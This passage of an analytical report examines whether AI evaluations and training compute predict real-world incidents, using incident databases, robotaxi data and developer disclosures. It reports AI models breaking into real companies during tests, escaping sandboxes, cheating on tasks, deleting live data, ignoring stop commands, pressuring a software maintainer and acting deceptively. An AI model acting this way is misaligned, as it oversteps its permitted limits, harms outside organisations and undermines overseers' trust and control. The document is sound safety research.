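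Abraham and colleagues also tried a coarser comparison. Borrowing from the way health agencies describe epidemics, they assigned each month to one of six phases according to the level of risk and its trend. The phases range from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to a lasting problem that is under control. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

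$$\kappa = \frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097} \approx 0.062.$$

Over the 85 months, the database and California's collision records agreed little more often than expected by chance. Agreement was impossible in 46 of those months because the database had no incidents, while California had collisions every month. In the other 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. This is slightly better, but still too little agreement for a regulator to rely on.

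The clearest failure concerns Cruise, which suspended its operations after one of its robotaxis reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged her in October 2023. Cruise's collisions in the compulsory reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, vehicle incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which the researchers attribute to heavier press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but someone relying on the database would have had no sign of the suspension.

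Abraham and colleagues argue that people can learn more by reading the entries than by fitting a statistical model to their counts. They used only the entries to identify Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the spread of Cruise's cars in 2022 and the cars' withdrawal in 2023. The paper also analyses the compulsory reports, so this wasn't a blind test. Still, the result suggests that the entries are more useful as accounts of particular events than as monthly totals.

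None of these figures applies directly to language models. A car crash happens in public and leaves visible damage, and the company whose car it was is easy to identify. Harm from a chatbot may build up in private over months, so the press may well miss more of it. Other harms from language models, such as invented citations in court filings, are well documented in public records. Nobody has data from mandatory reporting that would show how well the database covers either kind of harm.

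### Why the number of miles matters

A count alone can hide how much safer an activity has become. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, but a count of deaths would show much less improvement because people now fly so much more.

California's mileage reports allow a similar calculation for self-driving cars. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed flat, but the estimated rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years.

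Abraham and colleagues suggest that the growth in driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explains the number of incidents. But the falling rate has a p-value of 0.274, meaning that if the true rate had not changed, random variation would still produce a trend at least this steep about 27% of the time. The data are consistent with either a halved rate or an unchanged one.

Dividing by miles doesn't correct a biased count of incidents either. If California's collision reports also averaged ten a month in those four years, the compulsory data would give a rate of about 20 per million miles, about twelve times the rate from the database. The researchers also divided incidents from many places by miles from California alone, which inflates the database rate. Comparing that rate with the one for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, would therefore be badly misleading.

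### Why chatbots and deepfakes have no equivalent of miles

AI companies know how many conversations their chatbots have and how many tasks their agents run, but they don't publish these numbers for each model version. Williams and colleagues could calculate misbehaviour rates for ChatGPT because they worked from OpenAI's own records. Where AI reporting laws exist, they mostly cover serious incidents rather than usage.

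Even with full access, researchers would have to choose a unit for measuring incident rates, and that choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose two chatbots have ten recorded incidents each. The first has 100 million users who hold one conversation each, and the second has 10 million users who hold twenty each. The second chatbot's incident rate is ten times the first's per user but half the first's per conversation.

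Agents make the choice of unit even harder. One run may last a minute and change nothing, while another may last all night with access to a company's live database. Counting each as one run would hide that difference. The number of commands an agent carries out might be a better unit, but it would still count deleting a customer database the same as listing the files in a folder.

Surveys can give a rough estimate of how many people use a type of AI product. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites a survey by Common Sense Media of how teenagers use AI companions and another by Rock Health on consumers' use of AI for health. Such surveys are unlikely to show which version of a model people used, because most users wouldn't know.

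There may be nobody who could count the deepfake images people make, because anyone can download the software and run it on a private computer, where no company sees how many images it produces. As a stand-in for that count, Abraham and colleagues added up the "stars" for eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects they like to bookmark them. Older stars get less weight, so a star from two years ago counts half.

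The results depend heavily on using stars as a stand-in for use. People may star a tool they never open, and a criminal gang may make thousands of videos with a tool it never starred. The database recorded 6.7 deepfake incidents a month between January 2023 and January 2025, and 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, the highest rate in the data. Yet the adjusted measure of risk fell almost to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. The researchers say they cannot tell whether deepfakes had become less dangerous relative to their use or the number of stars had merely grown faster than the number of incidents.

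### Which model was it?

To compare an incident with an evaluation, a researcher needs to know which version of the model was involved, what settings it ran with, what tools it could use and which safeguards were active. An evaluation of a model with its filters off and a budget of 50 million tokens may provide little information about how the same model behaves in a customer-service chatbot.

The AI Incident Database has fields for the system's developer, the organisation or person who used it, the people harmed and the systems involved. Editors name a product or model if a source identifies it, but they don't require a version. According to the editors' guide, the exact model may be unknown, and editors should not guess the developer from a system's style or popularity. This protects the database from false attributions but leaves many gaps. For example, a fraud victim who hears a cloned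 voice cannot find out which software produced it.

Nobody seems to have published the share of entries that name a model version. The AI Incident Database tags some entries "unknown generative AI tools", including one about a fake investment video of Guernsey's chief minister. But editors are now replacing many "unknown" tags with descriptions such as "scammers", or removing them, so a count of that tag would miss many entries that don't identify a model.

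At least ten titles of entries from summer 2026 mention ChatGPT without a version. The events in those entries run from January 2025 to June 2026, a period in which OpenAI's releases included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A researcher who treated "ChatGPT" as one model would be combining systems with different training, test results and safeguards. One other title names a version, GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions. The full entries may contain more detail, and their sources more still, but someone would have to read them one by one.

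Incidents involving agents can be harder to connect to a model's test results. In Incident 1542, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a research director at Meta despite her commands to stop. The title names the agent software, OpenClaw, but not the model, and OpenClaw can run on models from different companies. Without knowing the model, a researcher cannot look up its test results. Even with the model's name, the researcher would need to know what access the agent had and how it received the commands to stop.

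Abraham and colleagues suggest that incident reports should include the model's size and whether anyone audited the system before release. Those two facts would help in comparing compute, evaluations and incidents, though readers would also need a version number to find the evaluation itself.

The AI's part in causing the harm is often the hardest thing to establish. In one entry, ChatGPT allegedly helped a gunman plan the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Atherton and McGregor stress that calling a system "implicated" doesn't mean it was solely responsible. To compare such a case with a test of uplift, a researcher would have to know what the gunman asked, how ChatGPT responded, and whether he could have found the same information with an ordinary web search.

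## Documented incidents set beside earlier evaluations

### Where recorded incidents fall on the compute scale

Systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which tracks incidents. Deepfake video is the largest category. Many of these systems used far less training compute than the legal thresholds.

Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, the EU threshold. Its list, which dates from about mid-2025, has 33 models and no image or audio generators. Epoch's figures for some well-known systems cover a wide range:

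| System | Main output | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Images | under $10^{23}$ | under 1% |
| Meta Movie Gen | Video | slightly under $10^{25}$ | just under 100% |
| Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | Video | probably over $10^{25}$ | over 100% |
| GPT-4o | Text | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 380% |
| Grok-3 | Text | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 4,600% |

The figure for Sora and Veo is speculative. Epoch inferred it from the quality of the videos and from the computing resources of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

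Even if half of all incidents involve media generators, the share involving one below the threshold is uncertain, because many entries don't identify the tool. A deepfake video may come from Sora or from a small face-swapping program on someone's laptop. Suppose 50 of 100 incidents involve media generators and 30 of those involve video. If every image and voice tool is below the threshold, then between 20 and 50 of the 100 incidents involve a media generator below it, depending on which video tools people used.

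These counts also don't measure severity. The $13,000 scam with the cloned voice is one entry, and so is a $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which hackers reportedly used an internal AI tool, as listed on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page. If large models caused only a few incidents but the worst ones, the counts would not show it. A compute threshold meant to catch catastrophes could therefore work as intended even if it missed nearly every deepfake.

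The harms that developers test for most carefully were also rare in the record, at least until 2026. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, most incidents attributed to malicious people in recent years are frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few are cyberattacks. In Atherton's roundup for summer 2026, 27 of the 148 new entries concern scams and impersonation, and 11 concern AI agents and cybersecurity together. This mix depends partly on what he chose to research.

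### Ten cases

The table below lists ten prominent cases beside evaluations of the same model or a closely related one. The compute figures are Epoch's estimates. "Unknown" means that a search of the public record did not settle the question.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Earlier evaluation | Result | Later event | Did the evaluation name this harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI companion | undisclosed | unknown | unknown | Death of Sewell Setzer, 14, in February 2024 (his mother alleged a link) | unknown |
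| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | OpenAI's launch tests, April 2025 | Mostly good | Excessive flattery; OpenAI withdrew the update | No |
| GPT-4o | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | OpenAI's system card, August 2024 | "Medium" risk; signs that users grew attached | Death of Adam Raine, 16, in April 2025 (his parents allege a link) | Partly |
| Claude Opus 4 | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ | Anthropic's biology tests, May 2025 | Could not rule out serious help with weapons | None confirmed | No event to match |
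| ChatGPT Agent | undisclosed | OpenAI's biology tests, July 2025 | "High", as a precaution | None confirmed | No event to match |
| Claude Code (model version unknown) | undisclosed | Anthropic's cyber tests of Claude 4, May 2025 | No formal limit to exceed | Espionage against about 30 organisations, September 2025 | Partly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | Anthropic's cyber tests, September 2025 | About twice the success rate of a model from February 2025 | Ransomware attacks on several organisations | Yes, broadly |
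| Grok's image tool | undisclosed | unknown | unknown | Sexualised images of real women and minors, from December 2025 | unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | undisclosed | OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | "High" in cybersecurity | Break-in at Hugging Face during a test, July 2026 | Partly |
| Claude Mythos 5 | undisclosed | Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limited release over cyber risk | Harmful software ran on 15 outside systems during a test, 2026 | Partly |

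Seven of the 60 cells are unknown, three each for Character.AI and Grok and one for the model behind the espionage campaign. Another seven are undisclosed compute figures. Compute estimates are available for only two models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, which is too few to show how compute relates to harm, and Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

Without a version number, it is also harder to match the incident to a compute scale. If the spies used a Claude 4 model, it could have been Sonnet 4, whose training compute Epoch estimates at $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or Opus 4, for which the estimate is three times as high.

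### Hackers who used Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers used a released product with its safeguards in place, so a pre-release evaluation would need to predict this kind of event.

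Anthropic tested the Claude 4 models for hacking skills before releasing them in May 2025, but its safety policy at the time had no formal cyber threshold. Unlike a high score in biology, a high cyber score would not have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. The tests covered the relevant field, but they did not include a forecast that someone would use one of the models to run an espionage campaign.

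Anthropic's warning about AI and cybersecurity came before the public learned of the campaign, but after the campaign had begun. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Around the time it released Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September, it argued that AI had reached a turning point in cybersecurity, based on tests in which models' hacking skills had doubled in six months. Anthropic mentioned this argument in its November announcement.

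An earlier incident was a better warning than any of these tests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal group had used Claude to obtain data from at least 17 organisations in a single month, including medical institutions and emergency services, and to write ransom demands, according to Mediafax's *Inteligenţa artificială devine o unealtă majoră pentru infracţiuni, avertizează Anthropic*. Anyone who read about this could have predicted, without any test scores, that other hackers would try something similar. Past incidents may be hard to improve on as forecasts of new ones, as past rates of misbehaviour were for ChatGPT's behaviour.

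The ransomware case is probably the closest match in the table. The AI Incident Database links Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the coding tool Cursor, to intrusions at organisations including a helicopter-deck certification agency and a title company. The database identifies the model version, Anthropic had published hacking results for that version at its release, and the harm came from criminal use. However, ransomware gangs were breaking into companies long before chatbots existed, so how much the model helped is unknown. It is also safe to predict that criminals will use almost any popular coding model for hacking.

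### The intrusions of 2026

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models obtained the solutions to a test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company disclosed that three Claude models had also broken into real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It did this in four separate runs.
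- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, which might never have entered any database if Anthropic had not looked for them.

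OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly described their models as good at hacking. OpenAI began treating its models as "High" in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* reports that in April, Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Mythos Preview because it feared misuse of the model's cyber skills. The companies were right that these models could break into real systems.

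But the warnings mostly concerned people who might misuse the models, and nobody had set out to attack any of these organisations. The models were working on practice exercises. Anthropic says that in the three incidents from July, Claude relied on basic weaknesses and found no complex flaws. A much weaker model might have managed the same intrusions, so the advanced skills behind the April warning may have contributed little to them. In the OpenAI case, however, the models did exploit a previously unknown flaw.

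The tests of what the models tend to do were less successful. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing did not predict misalignment this severe. It had seen milder versions, such as Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. But it had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted area and showed signs of both a simulation and the real internet. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests.

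In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. A better test of the models' behaviour might have predicted the incidents if the models were partly at fault, but no test of the models could have done so if the configuration error was the only cause.

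The same assessment weakened one of the more hopeful findings from July. Anthropic had cautiously noted that only its newest model stopped when it recognised a real target. When researchers reran that model from points in the original transcript, it usually continued the attack.

### Why these events cannot confirm a forecast about release

All four Claude incidents happened during cyber tests of the kind that Anthropic runs before release, with the usual safeguards switched off. In the Mythos 5 case, the evaluation and the incident were the same event. Such incidents are unusual, since the MIT AI Risk Repository classifies only 2% of reported incidents as occurring before deployment. A model's behavior in a faulty test without filters can't confirm a forecast of what customers will do with the model when filters are in place.

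AISI revealed a similar problem in August, when it said that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations in one of its tests. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent reportedly tried to add malicious code to a public software project and put pressure on the person in charge of it.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also says the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents, based on running those filters over the old transcripts. That test is reasonable evidence about those incidents but not about future ones.

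Incidents involving customers are better for testing a forecast. According to the AI Incident Database, GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory and, in another case, a software engineer's live database. Claude Opus 5 reportedly reset a live database during routine work. The entries name the model versions, and the damage happened after release. To use them, a researcher would need pre-release results on how often each model destroys data by mistake and the number of coding tasks it has carried out since release.

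### A rare denominator

Anthropic did publish something that is missing from nearly every other account of an AI incident, namely how many runs it searched. Depending on which of its figures one divides by, the same few intrusions produce very different rates:

| Runs or transcripts counted | Number | Affected runs | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs with possible internet access (July review) | 141,006 | 6 | 4.3 |
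| Transcripts flagged for closer review (September) | 9.2 million | 7 | 0.08 |
| All transcripts scanned (September) | 481 million | 7 | 0.0015 |

The highest rate is nearly 3,000 times the lowest. The 481 million transcripts include logs from non-cyber tests, training and sub-agents, and in most of these the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. The July figure is closer to what a forecaster needs, but that search missed some of the runs with internet access, including the one from January. The ideal denominator would be the number of hacking exercises in which the model actually had open internet access and could not solve the task as intended, but Anthropic hasn't published that number.

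The numerator is also less reliable than it looks, because four of the affected runs used the same exercise and hit the same company, which makes them closer to one event than to four. The July review found only three separate incidents. Even if these were independent and the search missed nothing, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 runs.

The September scan found all four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it is reliable. A scan with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four one time in 16.

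It is also unclear what to count as an incident. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions that it considered less severe. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Another model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them.

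The visa applications would probably count as a "control incident" under US government guidance from October, which defines the term as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and breaching its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A count of control incidents would therefore be higher than a count of harms. The guidance also defines near misses, and Anthropic may have had some of those too. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes models that exploited errors in the company's own test environments without compromising any outside system, but gives no number.

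To test whether evaluations predict incidents, researchers would need to compare each model's incident rate with its earlier scores. Anthropic would have to report the number of runs for each model to make that possible. Even a perfectly accurate overall rate would not be enough, because it combines all the models.

### Rebuilding the incidents afterwards

Anthropic has since tested eight released models in simulated versions of the incidents. One scenario was a misconfigured hacking exercise. Another was ordinary programming work that the model could complete only by getting around the limits of its test environment.

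| Model | Severely harmful action in hacking exercise | Attempted escape during programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5's 82% rate is high, but Anthropic built the scenario after the incident and based it partly on what happened, so the result cannot count as a prediction. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, has the third-lowest rate in the same column.

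The models also rank differently for recklessness in the two scenarios. The rank correlation between the columns is zero, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer across all the scenarios, but in its chart Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate of attempted escapes. A developer who had run only one of these tests before release could have misjudged which model was the most reckless.

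Neither column supports a simple link between scale and recklessness. Mythos 5.1 is newer than Mythos 5 and behaved much better in both scenarios. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the models' training compute, so outsiders can't check the link directly.

A third scenario, based on the attack on Hugging Face, allows a cleaner comparison. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in a way that encourages cheating on tasks did so in 38% of runs. The two versions of Opus 4.8 presumably share most of their training compute, so a relatively small amount of training of a particular kind raised the rate from 0% to 38%.

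Anthropic itself raises a caveat about all these rates. The models usually took harmful actions after correctly concluding that the situation was fake, so it is uncertain how often they would do the same on the real internet.

### Harms that the capability tests did not cover

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and too ready to endorse users' bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI later said that its automated tests and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

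Researchers had been measuring sycophancy since at least 2023, but OpenAI had not made sycophancy testing a condition of release. Training compute was almost constant in this case, because the GPT-4o of early April, the flattering version and the version OpenAI restored all came from the same original training run. Training compute therefore could not have predicted when the flattery would start or stop.

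Deaths linked to chatbots are harder to assess because the cause is usually in dispute. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion. His mother sued the company, alleging that the chatbot contributed to his death. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on the cause. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, which OpenAI denies.

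Cases of violent or unsafe content are few compared with scams. TechRound, citing a Cybernews analysis of the AI Incident Database, reports 37 such cases in 2025 and calls them the most severe category.

Tests for hacking or biological weapons could not have predicted these deaths. Tests of how a model responds to people in distress might have, if they had included long conversations, where OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable. A search found no published pre-release evaluation for Character.AI, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a test failed to detect the risk or no test was run.

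In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot, Grok, let users turn photographs of real women and minors into sexualised images. TIME cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and the UK's media regulator opened an investigation.

Grok is hard to place on the compute scale. The language model, Grok-3, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated compute above $10^{26}$ FLOP. But the images come from an image generator whose compute xAI hasn't disclosed, and a few months earlier Epoch had found no image generator above $10^{25}$. A researcher could therefore record this as a harm from one of the largest models in the world or from one well below the EU threshold. The first choice would make compute look like a better predictor of harm than the second would.

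Schoolchildren in Almendralejo had already done this with an app in 2023, so no evaluation was needed to show that image generators could do it. The relevant evaluation would have tested whether Grok's safeguards stopped it.

### Biology warnings without an attack

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own, as "High" in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking precautions because it could not rule this out. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

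As of October 2026, no confirmed attack matches those warnings. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, said in the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that there had been no major biological or chemical terrorism incident involving AI. He and his co-authors define a major incident as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Casper also mentioned an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about substances such as the poison ricin, but his remarks don't establish whether the answers helped.

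The absence of an attack is weak evidence about whether the warnings were justified. If the chance of a major attack were 2% a year, there would be about a 98% chance of no attack in the 15 months after July 2025. At 10% a year, that chance would still be about 88%. The laboratory trial with novices also did not establish how much models help. And "High" isn't a probability, so it can't be compared numerically with the outcome.

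In a September 2026 report, Anthropic said that safeguards on its older models had mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. It could no longer offer the same assurance for its current models, WDBO reports, and had restricted a wider range of biological questions.

The filters were also off at times. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. Even if all of these chats were harmless, they would be weak evidence about the risk from people who want to build weapons, because contractors doing paid data work are not a sample of such people.

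### Sorting the cases

For a rough sorting, "warned" can mean that a developer had published a test result or rating in the same broad field as the later harm, and "harmed" can include harm that is only alleged. The ten cases then divide as follows:

| | Harm followed | No confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Warned** | Claude Code (espionage), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (ransomware), OpenAI models (Hugging Face), Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent (both biology) |
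| **No known warning** | Character.AI, GPT-4o (flattery), GPT-4o (Adam Raine), Grok | None |

Small changes to the classification rules would change the table. Excluding the two cases that happened during testing would reduce the top-left cell from four to two. If the warning must also have come before the event and been more than a routine test, only the ransomware case remains, because the espionage campaign no longer qualifies. Counting OpenAI's remarks about users growing attached to GPT-4o as a warning would move Adam Raine's case up a row.

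Developers had warned of four of the eight harms in the table, and four of the six warnings came true. These figures don't show how well warnings predict harm in general, because the cases were included for their prominence. The bottom-right cell, for models that raised no concern and caused no harm, is empty for the same reason. There must be a great many such models, but people seldom write about them. Epoch's list of 33 large models includes some, such as Aramco Metabrain AI and Pangu Ultra, that rarely come up in discussions of AI incidents.

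Suppose there are really 200 combinations of a model and a type of harm:

| | Harm followed | No harm | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Not warned | 10 | 140 | 6.7% |

In this invented world, warnings are useful because harm is three times as likely after a warning as without one. Suppose someone compiles ten prominent cases and picks four of the ten harms that followed a warning, four of the ten that didn't, two of the 40 false alarms, and none of the 140 quiet cases. In that sample, harm occurred in 67% of the cases with a warning and 100% of the cases without one, so warnings would seem to make harm less likely. The sample has the same four counts as the real cases above.

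### How hindsight sharpens a broad warning

A vague warning covers more kinds of incident than a precise one, so it is more likely to match one by chance. If a warning covers a share $s$ of the kinds of incident that might occur, and $n$ unrelated incidents then happen, the chance that at least one matches the warning by luck is $1-(1-s)^n$.

With ten incidents, a warning that covers 5% of the possible incidents has a 40% chance of matching at least one by chance, and a warning that covers 30% has a 97% chance. Afterwards, people remember the match but forget how many other incidents would also have counted as one.

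OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o described early users whose language suggested that they were forming a connection with the model, and OpenAI said it would study emotional reliance. The card listed this as one concern among many and did not estimate how often it would lead to harm or how serious the harm would be. The warning reads like a specific forecast after a teenager's death, but it was general enough to apply equally well to other cases, such as lonely pensioners becoming attached to the model.

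In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that considered whether Mythos Preview might, on its own, exploit or tamper with the systems of an organisation using it, in ways that would make later disasters more likely. Three months later, news came that Claude models had broken into real companies. Those models attacked outsiders while trying to finish an exercise, which is a different risk from the one in the report. Summarising the report as "Anthropic warned that its models might attack computer systems" would again hide the difference and make the report seem to have predicted the intrusions.

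Forecasts of low risk are also harder to disprove when they are vague. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned autonomous actions by Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The 2026 intrusions are consistent with that forecast, since they happened in testing and none was a catastrophe, but a year without any intrusions would have been equally consistent with it.

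## Why a correlation would be hard to interpret

Suppose a researcher replaces the ten prominent cases with a complete list of models, with each model's evaluation score, training compute and number of recorded incidents. If she found a correlation of 0.7 between scores and incidents, she could not yet conclude that the evaluations had predicted the incidents. Scores and incidents can rise together even if high-scoring models are no more dangerous to use, and a test that measures danger well can show no correlation with incidents.

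### What goes into an incident count

For one model and one type of harm, the expected number of recorded incidents in a given period is

$$E[R] = N \times h \times q.$$

- $N$ is the exposure, such as the number of conversations or agent runs.
- $h$ is the harm rate, the average number of harms per use.
- $q$ is the chance that a harm enters the records under the name of the model that caused it.

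Abraham and colleagues name the same three factors to explain why a raw count can't show whether risk, use or press coverage has risen.

An evaluation is supposed to say something about $h$, which has parts of its own:

$$h = f(S, C) \times (1-b).$$

Here $S$ is the evaluation score, $C$ is the training compute, $f(S, C)$ is the harm rate the model would have without safeguards, and $b$ is the share of those harms that safeguards prevent. The function $f$ includes compute as well as the score because a large model may have dangerous abilities that the test didn't cover.

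The function $f$ also depends on who the users are, since the same model will cause more harm per use among fraudsters than among schoolteachers. $S$ is an imperfect measurement that changes with the token budget and sometimes with whether the model recognises the test.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log E[R] = \log N + \log f(S,C) + \log(1-b) + \log q.$$

The score's covariance with the left-hand side is the sum of its covariances with the four terms on the right. Only the term with $f$ reflects whether high-scoring models are more dangerous. The other three can produce a correlation where there is no such link, or cancel or reverse the correlation that a real link would produce.

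### More use and more attention

Two invented models show how exposure and reporting can mislead. Model B is the famous one, with five times the use and twice the chance that a harm gets reported:

| Illustration | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 500 million |
| Harms per million uses | 2 | 2 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a report | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 100 |

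If Model B is used ten times as much as Model A and has the same risk per use, it will have ten times the incidents. If it also has the higher evaluation score, as a newer flagship model probably would, the score will seem to have predicted the difference.

Dividing recorded incidents by use gives 0.1 per million uses for A and 0.2 for B, so B still looks twice as dangerous. To remove the remaining gap, the researcher would need to know how likely incidents involving A and B are to be reported, which is harder to find out than the number of uses.

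Whether to divide by use depends on the question. Model B does harm five times as many people, which matters to an agency deciding how many investigators to hire. B's capability may also add to the total harm by attracting users. But someone checking whether a hacking test identifies models that are dangerous to use needs the rate of harm per use. Abraham and colleagues expect that, without information about use, incident reports will lead people to believe that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

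### When a developer acts on the warning

Now take two invented models with equal use and equal reporting. The weaker one causes 2 harms per million uses and has no safeguards. The stronger one would cause 10 per million, and its developer learns this from an evaluation and adds safeguards that prevent 90% of the harms:

$$10 \times (1-0.9) = 1 \text{ per million}.$$

The evaluation correctly rated the stronger model as five times as dangerous as the weaker one, but because the developer acted on the warning, the stronger model will have half as much recorded harm. A researcher who compares scores with incidents will find that the higher score went with fewer incidents and may report that the test failed. If the developer had ignored the warning, the same test would have appeared to predict incidents very well.

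The direction of the result depends on what share of harms the stronger model's safeguards prevent. The stronger model causes more harm than the weaker one unless its safeguards prevent at least 80% of harms. Outsiders rarely know that share to within ten percentage points.

For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same model weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products. Mythos 5 is available to a small number of trusted partners, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is available to the general public, and when its classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests.

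The gap between the two configurations is large. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Mythos 5 scored 10.75 on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. A researcher has to choose which score to enter for Fable 5, although the training compute is the same either way. The higher score describes what an attacker could do after defeating the classifiers, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult but not impossible, while the lower score describes what most people who ask for help with hacking will get.

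Which model's test results are relevant also depends on the harm. Anthropic says the classifiers trigger in less than 5% of sessions, so the stronger model handles almost all other use. For accidental file deletion during ordinary programming, the relevant results would usually be those for Mythos 5. If Opus 4.8 takes over partway through a conversation that ends in harm, a database may well record the incident under Fable 5.

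Developers also fix smaller problems after testing. Anthropic found that the new model responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own app. The published scores therefore reflect a problem that should no longer affect most conversations in the app, though it may still affect products that other companies build on the model.

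A safeguard can affect how many harms are reported as well as how many occur. OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour in all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. Suppose such monitoring prevents half of 100 harms but doubles the chance that each of the rest comes to light, from 10% to 20%. There would be 10 recorded incidents with or without monitoring, so the count would not show that monitoring had halved the harms.

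### Models that the public never gets

If a developer withholds a model because of a bad test result, there is no real-world outcome to compare with that result. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what it had permission to do.

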